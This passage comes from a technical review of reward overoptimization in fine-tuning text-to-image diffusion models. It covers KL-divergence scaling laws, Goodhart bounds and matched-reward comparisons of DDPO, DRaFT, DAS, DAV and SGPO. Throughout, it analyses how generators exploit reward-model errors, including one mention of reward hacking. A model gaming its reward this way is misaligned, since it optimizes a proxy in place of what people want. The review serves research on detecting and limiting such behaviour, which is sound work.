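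The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, with a gain of $\beta d$. To see what this means in nats, take the invented values $\alpha_{\text{bon}} = 1$, $\beta_{\text{bon}} = 0.25$, $\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 0.45$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.15$:

| KL (nats) | d | True gain, best-of-n | True gain, reinforcement learning |
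|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples, and has lost its whole gain by 16 nats. Reinforcement learning keeps improving until about 55 nats. So even if both formulas held exactly for images, a KL divergence of 16 nats would mean severe overoptimization for best-of-n and none for reinforcement learning.

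Within one method, the text results are more encouraging. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. When they varied the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, the gold score at a given divergence stayed the same. The gold score also peaked at almost the same divergence for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality.

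All of this evidence is about text. The gold model used by Gao and colleagues was also a reward model, so it may make some of the same errors as the proxies. Gao and colleagues leave open whether their results hold in other settings and how much the gold model differs from what people want. Researchers would need to measure the curves again for images, because both their shape and their constants may differ.

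### A limit on reward per nat

There is a theoretical reason to expect reward to depend on the square root of KL divergence. Mroueh assumes that the base model's rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme scores are at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution with some standard deviation $\sigma$. Formally, for every number $\lambda$,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\lambda(r-\bar r)}\big] \le \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2},$$

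where $\bar r$ is the base model's average reward. The proof uses a standard inequality, which holds for any function $f$ of the image:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f] \le \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) + \log\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^f].$$

Setting $f = \lambda(r - \bar r)$ and dividing by $\lambda$ shows that the gain in reward is at most $\mathrm{KL}/\lambda + \lambda\sigma^2/2$. The best choice of $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}/\sigma$, which gives

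$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[r] \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})}.$$

For Gaussian scores, this is the minimum that earlier sections used, $\delta^2/2$ nats for a gain of $\delta$ standard deviations. The general version covers every method and any reward with sub-Gaussian tails, including all rewards with a fixed minimum and maximum. A gain of $3\sigma$ therefore needs at least 4.5 nats. The bound limits how much the proxy reward can rise at a given KL divergence, but even a large divergence doesn't guarantee any gain.

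Mroueh also studies how much of the proxy gain carries over to the true objective. Suppose the proxy never differs from the true objective by more than $\varepsilon$. For best-of-n, the true gain is then at most

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2\Big(\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}\Big)} + 2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_n,$$

where $\mathrm{TV}_n$ is the bound on total variation, 0.78 for $n = 16$. The same reasoning gives a more useful lower limit, since the true gain must be at least the proxy gain minus $2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_n$. If aesthetic scores for a prompt are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.33, best-of-16 adds 0.58 points on average. The true objective must then improve if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.37 points. But $\varepsilon$ has to cover every image, including ones that nobody has rated, so this is hard to check.

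For other methods, the same limit holds with the method's own total variation. Total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, but this bound reaches 1, the largest possible total variation, at 2 nats. Above 2 nats, it no longer distinguishes a moderate KL divergence from an enormous one.

For an ideal KL-penalized run, Mroueh assumes that the proxy overestimates the true objective more and more as the model moves away from the base. The result is

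$$\text{true gain} \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})} - \delta\,\mathrm{KL}(p^*_{\text{true}}\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}).$$

Here $p^*$ is the distribution tilted by the proxy, $p^*_{\text{true}}$ is the one tilted by the true objective at the same temperature, and $\delta$ is the overestimation per nat. If the two divergences were equal, the right side would be $d(\sqrt2\,\sigma - \delta d)$, which has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. So steadily growing overestimation would be enough to produce such a curve. But the decline comes from assuming this growth, and the theory doesn't show that any particular image reward behaves this way.

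### The reward model's training data

The same KL divergence may be safe with one reward model and excessive with another. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons between possible answers, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. The true gain is then at most

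$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Once the KL divergence passes $\log(1+2pM)$, moving further from the base model can't raise this limit. Using ten times as many comparisons extends the useful range by only about 2.3 nats. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted pattern on text, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and found that it explained at least 97% of the variation in their results.

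Their theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models can generalize to new images, whether they have learned that people dislike extra fingers or learned to score strong colour highly. We therefore can't use the formula to work out how many nats PickScore or HPSv2 can support.

Replacing the reward model during a run would also change how much overoptimization occurs at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a reinforcement learning run into $k$ equal stages, and training a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the true gain at the same total distance $d$. They assume that distances add across stages and that the constants stay the same, and they didn't test the prediction.

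### Three ways to move half a nat

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities changed, not what the images contain. Suppose that, for the prompt "a parrot", composition and colour saturation vary independently and both follow Gaussian distributions. Each of these three changes gives a KL divergence of about 0.5 nats:

| Change from the base model | Effect on a typical image | Effect on rare faults |
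|---|---|---|
| Composition improves by one standard deviation | Better layout | None |
| Saturation rises by one standard deviation | Stronger colour | None |
| 5% of images have a fault that was one in 1.2 million | None | 60,000 times as common |

The first two changes mildly reweight the base model's images, each moving the average image from the middle of the base model's range to about its 84th percentile on the affected feature. People would probably like the better composition, but they might dislike the stronger colour.

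The third generator leaves 95% of its output alone and puts the rest on images the base model almost never makes. Its KL divergence is

$$0.05\log\frac{0.05}{1/1{,}200{,}000} + 0.95\log 0.95 \approx 0.50\ \text{nats}.$$

On average, one of every 20 parrot images made with it would be faulty. These faults would only slightly lower the average held-out score, unless that score penalized them very heavily.

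Best-of-3 sampling, which has a KL divergence of 0.43 nats, could make this fault at most three times as common. Training has no such limit, and in the extreme case that Jena and colleagues analyse, the model ends up generating only one image.

Whether optimization would favour the third generator depends on how highly the reward model scores the fault. If the reward measures saturation, the second generator gains one standard deviation of reward. To match it, the faulty images would have to average 20 standard deviations above the mean, since they make up only a twentieth of the output. If scores are Gaussian, even the top one in 1.2 million base images averages only about 5 standard deviations above the mean. If the faulty images scored that high, the third generator would gain about 0.25 standard deviations, so the mild change would raise the reward about four times as much for the same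 half a nat.

### When rare errors are very large

That reassuring result depends on extreme scores being very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very high score falls more slowly than any exponential.

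Suppose the chance that a base image scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$ for every $t$ above 1. Scores above 100 then occur once in 10,000 images. Raising their share to one in 100 increases the average score by about 2, with a KL divergence of only 0.036 nats. Scores above 10,000 occur once in 100 million images. Raising their share to one in 10,000 also adds about 2 to the average, but with a KL divergence of only 0.0008 nats. If those scores come from errors in the reward model, the average proxy reward doubles from 2 to about 4 with almost no change in real quality.

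Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, and true quality has light tails but no upper limit. But they say that independence probably fails in practice. It fails for an image reward that favours oversaturated colour, because oversaturation both increases the error and lowers true quality.

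They tested the tails of two language reward models. For one of them, scores on 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly Gaussian. They also searched for unusual strings that the reward model scores highly. Using the best string in 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026, far less than favouring the chat model's better ordinary answers would. For these reward models, rare extreme outputs seem to be a poor way to gain reward under a KL penalty.

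Many image rewards have a maximum, so they can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Examples include pass-or-fail checks and PickScore, which is bounded because it compares vectors of fixed length. But a capped score can still give a rare fault an unusually large bonus. In Zhai and colleagues' comparison, noise optimization raised the aesthetic score 11 standard deviations above the base average. If scores were Gaussian that far out, putting 5% of a generator's output on such images would require a KL divergence of about 3 nats for a gain of 0.55 standard deviations. Mild reweighting could produce the same gain with 0.15 nats. We don't know whether scores are Gaussian in that range, and a generator trained by following gradients may not raise the reward with the least possible KL divergence.

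### Why KL values from different methods don't match

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n to either improve or worsen results. Without a penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, whereas in best-of-n it grows with the log of the number of samples. Some changes made during training may be unrelated to the reward and increase the KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods.

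The comparison is harder still for images. A language model's finished text contains every token it generated, so the KL divergence between generation paths equals the KL divergence between outputs. For a trained image generator, the path KL can be much larger than the output KL, so plotting it beside the output KL of best-of-n could make training seem to change the outputs far more than it does.

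Methods also apply the reward at different denoising steps. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that many reinforcement learning and reward backpropagation methods fit a common training objective and differ mainly in how they estimate the direction of higher reward and how strongly they push at each step. Two models can therefore have the same total path KL even though one has mostly changed composition in the early steps and the other texture in the late steps.

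*TempFlow-GRPO* (2025), for example, reports a lower KL divergence than Flow-GRPO throughout training and takes this as a sign that its method better preserves the original model. That may be right, but some of the difference may come from which steps the method emphasizes rather than from smaller changes to the images. In Lee and colleagues' analysis, TempFlow-GRPO pushes the model harder at steps with more sampling noise, where a shift of a given size adds less to the KL divergence.

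KL divergence also depends on the reference model. Users normally run a text-to-image generator with classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt, and the same weights produce a different distribution without it. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) measures its KL penalty from the guided version, because the unguided version produces weaker images and a strong penalty would pull training toward them. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026), the reference for some runs is a model that has already had one round of training, so their KL divergence doesn't measure distance from the original base model.

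Finally, an average KL over prompts can hide large changes on a few of them. A model that moves 0.5 nats on every prompt has the same average as one that moves 50 nats on one prompt in a hundred and leaves the others alone. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) compared Flow-GRPO models trained with and without a KL penalty and found a similar problem with average scores. The models' average success rates differed by only 0.006, but their rates on 117 of 553 prompts differed by more than 0.1. When prompted for a cow and a horse, the base model succeeded in 9 of 32 images, the penalized model in 30, and the unpenalized model, which had settled on one composition, in 3.

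### Evidence from images

No published image study seems to plot a held-out score or human votes against measured KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues did for text. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) comes closest, because it reports the KL divergence from the pretrained model during training. It also reports final CLIP, PickScore and HPSv2 scores for five reinforcement learning algorithms, including on prompts outside the training set. In the runs trained only on GenEval 2, those three scores serve as held-out rewards. Plotting them against KL at many points during each run would show whether the algorithms follow a common curve.

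Other experiments have only some of what is needed to answer this question. *Implicit Diffusion* (2024) tracks reward and estimated KL divergence on small image datasets, but its reward is brightness, and it has no separate measure of whether the pictures improve. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) trains a proxy reward model on rated photographs and uses the LAION aesthetic predictor as the true (gold) reward, but it tracks the proxy score over the course of training rather than against KL divergence. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* tries three strengths of KL penalty with ImageReward and tracks brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness. Such measurements would help show which image features account for a given KL divergence.

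For best-of-n, the formula can be used to convert results plotted against the number of images to KL divergence. In Bhatnagar's experiment, where a vision-language model picked the image, the success rate rose from 41.2% with one image to 58.8% with 16 and 60.3% with 32. The limit on KL divergence rose from 0 to 1.84 and then 2.50 nats. If the gain had grown with the square root of that limit, the rate for 32 images would have been about 61.7%. The shortfall is consistent with a flattening curve, but two points are too few to locate its peak, and tied scores could make the real divergence smaller than the limit.

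Image and text results also differ on KL penalties. For text, Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) reports that the two are not equivalent for images. With a suitable penalty, training took longer but reached the same high reward as an unpenalized run and preserved image quality. Mao and colleagues found the penalty hard to tune, because a large weight held back the reward and a small one didn't prevent reward hacking.

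The Flow-GRPO result shows that two models can have the same reward and very different image quality. It doesn't show that they would differ at the same KL divergence, since the penalized model may have reached that reward while staying closer to the base model. Comparing checkpoints at the same measured divergence would settle this.

Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score was a better guide than KL divergence for comparing methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning were much more alike, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold score, but it eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

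## At the same reward, which approach damages images most?

In the few experiments that compare approaches at about the same aesthetic score, ordinary reinforcement learning and reward backpropagation do the most damage. At a score near 7, both make images much more alike and lower held-out scores. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) with tempering reaches the same score with almost no measured damage. Nearly all of this evidence comes from animal pictures made with Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. It doesn't cover best-of-n, which almost never reaches such a score.

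If two methods reach different rewards, we can still compare them when one has both the higher reward and the less damaged images. But when the method with the higher reward also damages images more, as is often the case in tables of final scores, we can't tell which would do more damage at the same reward.

### Animal pictures with a score of 7

In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score, with 45 animal names as prompts. They compared DDPO (reinforcement learning), AlignProp (reward backpropagation) and their own reinforcement-learning method, TDPO, when each model's images scored between about 6.9 and 7.1. All the images came from the same random seed.

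At the same reward, AlignProp and DDPO both lost variety. AlignProp drew everything in one painting style, while DDPO's images looked like photographs, with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds even when the prompt was "shark" or "fish". TDPO produced both paintings and photographs, with backgrounds that suited the animals better. Zhang and colleagues describe the AlignProp and DDPO images as saturated in style, background and sunlight, by which they seem to mean uniform rather than strongly coloured.

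They also tried prompts the models had not seen in training, such as "Four wolves in the park" and "A dog on the moon", again at a score of about 7. They thought TDPO followed these prompts better, but their evidence is sample images, with no human ratings or count of errors.

DDPO uses the finished image's score as the reward for every denoising step. TDPO instead trains a second network, the critic, to predict that score from the partly denoised latent. The reward for a step is then

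$$\mathcal{T}(x_t) = r(x_0) - \hat R_\phi(x_t),$$

the amount by which the final score exceeds the critic's prediction $\hat R_\phi$. TDPO also updates the generator after each denoising step, or 100 times per round of sampling, where the original DDPO makes two updates. A variant called TDPO-R resets the critic's active neurons every ten rounds, which raised held-out scores further. Resetting the inactive neurons lowered them.

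Zhang and colleagues plotted a held-out score against the training reward throughout each run. The held-out score was ImageReward when they trained on the aesthetic score, PickScore when they trained on HPSv2, and HPSv2 when they trained on PickScore. TDPO and TDPO-R did better than DDPO and AlignProp in all three cases. These curves are more useful than a single matched point because readers can compare methods at any reward they both reach.

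The curves show that settings matter as well as the general approach. Zhang and colleagues ran a second version of DDPO with 100 updates per round and a lower learning rate. It gained reward faster than the original but overoptimized more.

### Training and SMC at the same score

The clearest numbers come from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*. They optimized Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the aesthetic score on 40 animal prompts, using ImageReward as a held-out reward. They measured diversity as the average LPIPS distance between pairs of generated images. LPIPS uses the features of a recognition network to estimate how different two images look. In their experiments, an epoch is one round of sampling and training.

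| Method | Aesthetic score | LPIPS diversity | ImageReward | Training GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | – |
| DDPO, 100 epochs | 6.08 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 18 |
| DDPO, 200 epochs | 6.44 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 36 |
| DDPO, 400 epochs | 6.84 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 72 |
| DDPO, 500 epochs | 6.82 | 0.44 | −0.44 | 90 |
| DDPO with KL penalty | 6.93 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 83 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 | not given |
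| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| DRaFT with KL penalty | 6.78 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 220 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 | none |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 | 82 |
| DAV with KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 | 99 |

DRaFT, a form of reward backpropagation, and DAS, the tempered SMC method, both reached an average reward of 7.22. DRaFT lost 29% of the base model's diversity and most of its ImageReward score, while DAS kept all the diversity and raised ImageReward. The diversity result is fairly secure, since the gap of 0.19 is almost five times DRaFT's standard deviation over three seeds. DRaFT's ImageReward score varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.64, so the size of the ImageReward gap is uncertain.

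LPIPS here compares images across all the prompts, so a model that drew one fixed picture per animal could still get a reasonable score. Lee and colleagues also plot diversity within each prompt during training, and DRaFT and DDPO lost much of that too.

DAS must also have moved a long way from the base model. The best-of-n results on similar prompts, discussed earlier under noise optimization, implied that scores for a single prompt have a standard deviation of about 0.33 points. If scores are Gaussian with that spread, any method needs at least 15 nats of KL divergence to average 7.22. DRaFT may have diverged far more, but Lee and colleagues don't report the divergence of either method.

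### Is reward backpropagation worse than reinforcement learning?

The numbers from Lee and colleagues don't support a difference in image damage between reward backpropagation and reinforcement learning. Many researchers expect backpropagation to do more damage because it can follow the reward model's gradient into the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, describe reinforcement learning as less susceptible to overoptimization but slower.

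DRaFT's score is higher than DDPO's, so comparing them at the same score requires an estimate of DRaFT's results earlier in training. Linear interpolation between the base model and DRaFT's result gives a diversity of 0.50 and an ImageReward of 0.34 at DDPO's score of 6.84. DDPO's actual values were 0.48 and 0.28. If DRaFT's damage grew faster towards the end of training, as damage often does, its actual values at 6.84 would have been better than these estimates. ImageReward varies widely between DDPO runs, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the two approaches are roughly level on this evidence.

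DDPO's results also show a limit of comparing methods at the same reward. Its reward was practically the same after 400 and 500 epochs, but its ImageReward score fell from 0.28 to −0.44. Reinforcement learning would therefore look far worse if the comparison used the later model. A fair comparison should use the first checkpoint at which each method reaches the chosen reward.

Moderate reinforcement learning did little harm. After 100 epochs, DDPO had gained about 0.7 points and kept nearly all its diversity, and its ImageReward score was slightly higher than the base model's.

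### Search followed by training

DAV, Lee and colleagues' method, alternates between search and training. Its search for high-scoring images is much like that of DAS. At each denoising step, it draws four gradient-guided candidates and chooses among them by weight. DAV then trains the generator to imitate the denoising paths it found, and starts the next search from the improved generator. The training minimizes the KL divergence from the search results to the model, which penalizes the model for leaving out any kind of image that the search produced.

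The comparison between DAV and DRaFT isn't matched, but DAV has a higher aesthetic score, higher ImageReward and more diversity. It also beats DDPO on all three. So a method that changes the weights can do less damage than ordinary reward training, even when it uses the reward's gradient. However, DAV took about 48 times as many GPU-hours as DRaFT.

DAV weakens the reward in the early denoising steps, which may explain part of its advantage. It multiplies the reward's influence at step $t$ by $0.9^{t-1}$, where $t$ counts down from 50, so the reward has 0.6% of its full influence at the first step and about 8% halfway through. When Lee and colleagues changed 0.9 to 0.95, which raised the influence at the first step to about 8%, the model overoptimized. This is good evidence because they changed only one setting. It also agrees with results from DAS, which weakens the reward early on through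 tempering and does much worse without it.

Users can also run DAV's search again when generating images with the trained model. This raised the aesthetic score to 9.18, with a diversity of 0.53 and an ImageReward of 0.91. The aesthetic score is higher than that of DAS but the other two measures are worse, so we can't tell which would do more damage at the same score. With a KL penalty in training, DAV's search reached an aesthetic score of 8.66 and an ImageReward of 1.14, slightly above that of DAS, but diversity was still lower at 0.58.

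Lee and colleagues also tested rewards based on file size, which have no usable gradient. When the reward favored images that compress badly, DAV scored higher than DDPO and its sample images showed more recognizable animals. This suggests that DAV's advantage doesn't depend entirely on the reward's gradient, although the recognizability comparison rests only on example images.

### DAS compared with guidance and other training methods

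Kim and colleagues compared DAS with a wider range of methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They plotted HPSv2, ImageReward and two diversity measures against the target reward, either the aesthetic score or PickScore. The baselines were DDPO, TDPO, AlignProp with and without a KL penalty, three gradient-guidance methods and, for PickScore, Diffusion-DPO, which trains directly on human preferences.

The trained models generally had high target scores, low diversity and poor held-out scores. AlignProp with a KL penalty followed the same pattern. The guidance methods kept their diversity and held-out scores but raised the target reward only a little. DAS scored high on all three, and when PickScore was the target, it did better than the trained models on the target score and on every measure of damage.

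Gradient guidance appears to do little damage in these plots mainly because it raised the reward so little. Matching the rewards would require stronger guidance or a much earlier checkpoint of each trained model. The plots therefore don't show whether guidance damages images less than training does at the same reward.

DAS also had an advantage over the trained models in this experiment. Kim and colleagues tested the trained models on prompts outside their training set, so those models had to generalize, whereas DAS optimizes each image for its own prompt. This is a real benefit of optimizing during sampling, but it requires running several particles and computing reward gradients for every image.

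In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues compared DAS with SEIKO at nearly matched rewards. Each method could obtain only 1,024 aesthetic scores, so it had to learn a substitute reward model from them and optimize that. SEIKO optimizes the substitute using AlignProp with a KL penalty. UCB and Bootstrap are two ways of allowing for the substitute's uncertainty.

| Method | Aesthetic score | HPSv2 | ImageReward | LPIPS diversity |
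|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIKO, UCB | 6.88 | 0.25 | −0.31 | 0.51 |
| DAS, UCB | 6.77 | 0.28 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| SEIKO, Bootstrap | 6.51 | 0.25 | −1.01 | 0.49 |
| DAS, Bootstrap | 6.73 | 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.65 |

DAS scored slightly lower on the target than SEIKO with UCB, but that gap seems much too small to explain how much better it did on ImageReward and LPIPS. It scored higher on the target than SEIKO with Bootstrap and still did much better on both. But its advantage in diversity depends on the measure. On one based on the entropy of CLIP features, DAS and SEIKO with Bootstrap were practically tied, at 40.6 and 40.4.

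Kim and colleagues also optimized a weighted sum of the aesthetic score and CLIPScore, and DAS achieved the best trade-offs between the two. For a prompt that asked for classic cars, people and a dog, DAS consistently drew the dog when the aesthetic score had less than 90% of the weight, while the trained models sometimes left the dog out. This is only one prompt, and the reward included CLIPScore, so the result is weak evidence about how well the methods follow prompts when the reward ignores them.

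### Seven training methods at a score of 6

*Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared several reinforcement-learning and related methods more systematically at matched reward. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method until the model's aesthetic score was close to 6.0, then evaluated the results on 12 other measures, five of which are in the next table. NIQE estimates low-level distortion, such as noise and blur, and lower values are better. FID presumably measures distance from the base model's images, since the base model has no FID entry.

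| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | CLIPScore | FID | LPIPS diversity | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.51 | 0.916 | 0.243 | – | 0.646 | 4.13 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 0.897 | 0.239 | 95.2 | 0.601 | 6.97 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 0.793 | 0.242 | 63.3 | 0.643 | 4.80 |
| D3PO | 5.97 | 0.829 | 0.240 | 72.4 | 0.640 | 5.00 |
| B2DiffusionRL | 6.03 | 0.965 | 0.241 | 53.3 | 0.647 | 5.65 |
| DenseReward | 6.01 | 0.723 | 0.244 | 74.3 | 0.548 | 5.03 |
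| TDPO | 6.07 | 0.676 | 0.232 | 101.4 | 0.517 | 6.05 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 0.998 | 0.244 | 49.4 | 0.653 | 4.27 |

Even at this modest reward, diversity ranges from 0.52 to 0.65 across the methods. That gap is more than two-thirds as large as the one between DRaFT and DAS at a reward of 7.22, so the choice of training method can matter almost as much as the choice between training and SMC.

SGPO is the method that Yan and colleagues propose, used here on top of DDPO. It divides denoising into three stages. In the early stage, it rewards the generator for moving away from the starting noise. In the middle stage, it uses the aesthetic score plus a bonus for changes that improve the match to the prompt, as judged by a model such as CLIP. In the late stage, the reward is

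$$-\tfrac12\,\|\hat x_0(x_t)-x_0^{\text{base}}\|^2,$$

which penalizes distance from the base model's image for the same prompt.

SGPO ranks first or second on all 12 measures, but some of them overlap with its training. The late-stage reward is higher for images close to the base model's, which should lower FID if FID is measured against the base model's images. CLIPScore also overlaps with the training if CLIP supplied the middle-stage bonus. The improvements in NIQE and ImageReward are stronger evidence because SGPO doesn't train on them directly.

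At nearly equal reward, DPOK, which uses a KL penalty, did better than DDPO, which doesn't, on 11 of the 12 measures, all except ImageReward. The two methods differ in other ways too, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference. Results from Lee and colleagues, at higher scores, show less benefit from a KL penalty. Adding one to DDPO left diversity almost unchanged, and the rise in ImageReward was well within the variation between runs. Adding one to DRaFT preserved much more diversity, partly because the score was lower, but ImageReward was still only 0.23.

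The penalty in the DDPO run may also have been weaker than it appears. Lee and colleagues set it at 0.3 aesthetic points per nat. Under the same Gaussian assumption as before, reaching a score of 6.93 takes at least 10.7 nats, so the penalty would have been at least 3.2 points, more than the 1.5-point gain in aesthetic score. The trained model would then have scored lower on the training objective than the untrained one. Either the scores aren't Gaussian that far out, or the training code averages or rescales the KL divergence.

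Yan and colleagues also plotted damage against aesthetic score. SGPO's damage changed little up to a score of 7 and rose slightly late in training, but it stayed lower than the other methods' throughout. Their tests on the newer FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 models compared methods after equal amounts of training rather than at equal reward.

### Damage by approach

The matched comparisons cover reinforcement learning, reward backpropagation and SMC. For other approaches, the table uses the final scores from earlier sections. The numbers after "at" are aesthetic scores.

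| Approach | Colour and style | Artifacts | Diversity | Prompt adherence | Held-out reward | Reward matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DDPO) | Similar sunlight and backgrounds at 7 | NIQE worsens from 4.13 to 6.97 at 6.0 | LPIPS falls from 0.65 to 0.48 at 6.84 | CLIPScore falls from 0.243 to 0.239 at 6.0 | ImageReward falls from 0.90 to 0.28 at 6.84 | Yes, at 6.0 and 7 |
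| Reward backpropagation | One painting style at 7 (AlignProp) | No matched measurement | LPIPS falls from 0.65 to 0.46 at 7.22 (DRaFT) | Worse than TDPO in sample images at 7 | ImageReward falls from 0.90 to 0.19 at 7.22 | Yes, at 7 and 7.22 |
| SMC with tempering (DAS) | No matched measurement | No matched measurement | LPIPS unchanged at 7.22 | Good in sample images | ImageReward rises from 0.90 to 1.07 at 7.22 | Yes, at 7.22 |
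| Search followed by training (DAV) | Varied backgrounds in sample images | No matched measurement | LPIPS falls from 0.65 to 0.53 at 8.04 | CLIPScore holds up during training | ImageReward rises from 0.90 to 0.95 at 8.04 | No, but higher reward with less damage than DRaFT |
| Gradient guidance | Not measured | Not measured | Mostly kept | Not measured | Mostly kept | No, much lower reward |
| Noise optimization (DNO) | Some animals change colour under brightness rewards | Not counted | Not compared | Suffers when the reward conflicts with the prompt | Aesthetic score falls when the target is PickScore | No, except for a few image pairs |
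| Best-of-n | Not measured | At most n times the base rate | Falls in large ImageNet searches | CLIPScore falls slightly when selecting on aesthetics | Usually rises slightly | No |

None of the comparisons at matched reward measures colour saturation, which is a serious gap. Measuring saturation and contrast at those matched points would be easy and would show whether DAS avoids garish colour or only preserves variety.

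Artifacts are almost as poorly covered. NIQE worsened for every method in the comparison at 6.0, but it wouldn't detect a fifth leg on a cleanly drawn horse. It also disagrees with BRISQUE, another distortion measure that Yan and colleagues report. TDPO's images scored about the same as the base model's on BRISQUE (8.08 against 8.02, where lower is better) but much worse on NIQE.

For noise optimization, the best evidence is the PickScore experiment by Kim, Gouk and Hospedales. Null-TTA scored higher than DNO on PickScore, the target, and on every held-out score, so DNO did more damage than was necessary to reach its PickScore. The experiment doesn't show whether DNO or DAS does more damage at the same reward, because DNO had a higher PickScore than DAS but lower ImageReward and aesthetic scores.

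### How much the comparisons prove

Each of these research groups found that its own method did best overall. The results for TDPO are a reason for caution about such findings. Zhang and colleagues designed TDPO to prevent overoptimization, and it did best in their comparison at a score of 7. When Yan and colleagues tested it at a score of 6.0, it came last on 8 of the 12 measures. Lee and colleagues found that it had the lowest diversity of any method in their table. Kim and colleagues also reported that it failed to prevent overoptimization of the aesthetic score.

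The base model may explain part of the disagreement, since Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the other groups used 1.5. Training settings could also matter. A method that does well in its developers' experiments may not do well in another group's. The result for DAS is stronger because Lee and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, also found that DAS kept diversity and ImageReward high. But they took their animal prompts from the DAS paper, so the two tests aren't entirely independent.

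The baselines probably got less attention than the new methods. Lee and colleagues tested several values for each of four DAV settings, but reported only one KL weight each for DDPO and DRaFT. They based their version of DRaFT on AlignProp's code because the original code wasn't public. Zhang and colleagues ran AlignProp with its default settings on a different version of Stable Diffusion than AlignProp's developers used, and didn't compare against DRaFT, DPOK or ReFL. Better tuning might reduce the damage these baselines do to images, though nobody knows by how much.

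The choice of checkpoint can also make a method look better or worse. Lee and colleagues say they used the last checkpoint before collapse for both DDPO and DRaFT. But DRaFT's ImageReward had already fallen from 0.90 to 0.19 by then, so it had clearly overoptimized. Stopping DDPO after 200 epochs would have kept its ImageReward at 0.85, with an aesthetic score 0.4 points lower. These tables therefore show how the methods behave under strong optimization rather than with careful early stopping.

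One-word animal prompts make collapse easy to see, but they can't show whether an approach gets counts, positions or lettering wrong. The approaches may also rank differently under rewards that do use the prompt. Kim and colleagues tested PickScore with more varied prompts, and DAS still compared well with training.

Compute is hard to equalize because training happens once, while sampling is repeated for every image. DRaFT took 1.7 GPU-hours to train, after which each image takes about as much compute as one from the base model. DAS needs no training but multiplies the compute needed for each image. A comparison at equal compute therefore depends on whether someone wants ten images or ten million. This difference matters less for judging damage at a given reward, but it affects how far people are likely to push each method.

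Human evidence is also limited. Yan and colleagues asked people to compare images from SGPO with those from FLUX trained with Flow-GRPO, SDXL trained with DDPO, and both base models. SGPO won most comparisons, but the researchers used PickScore as the target and didn't match the methods' scores. They also asked about overall visual quality, so the results don't show whether SGPO drew fewer deformed bodies.

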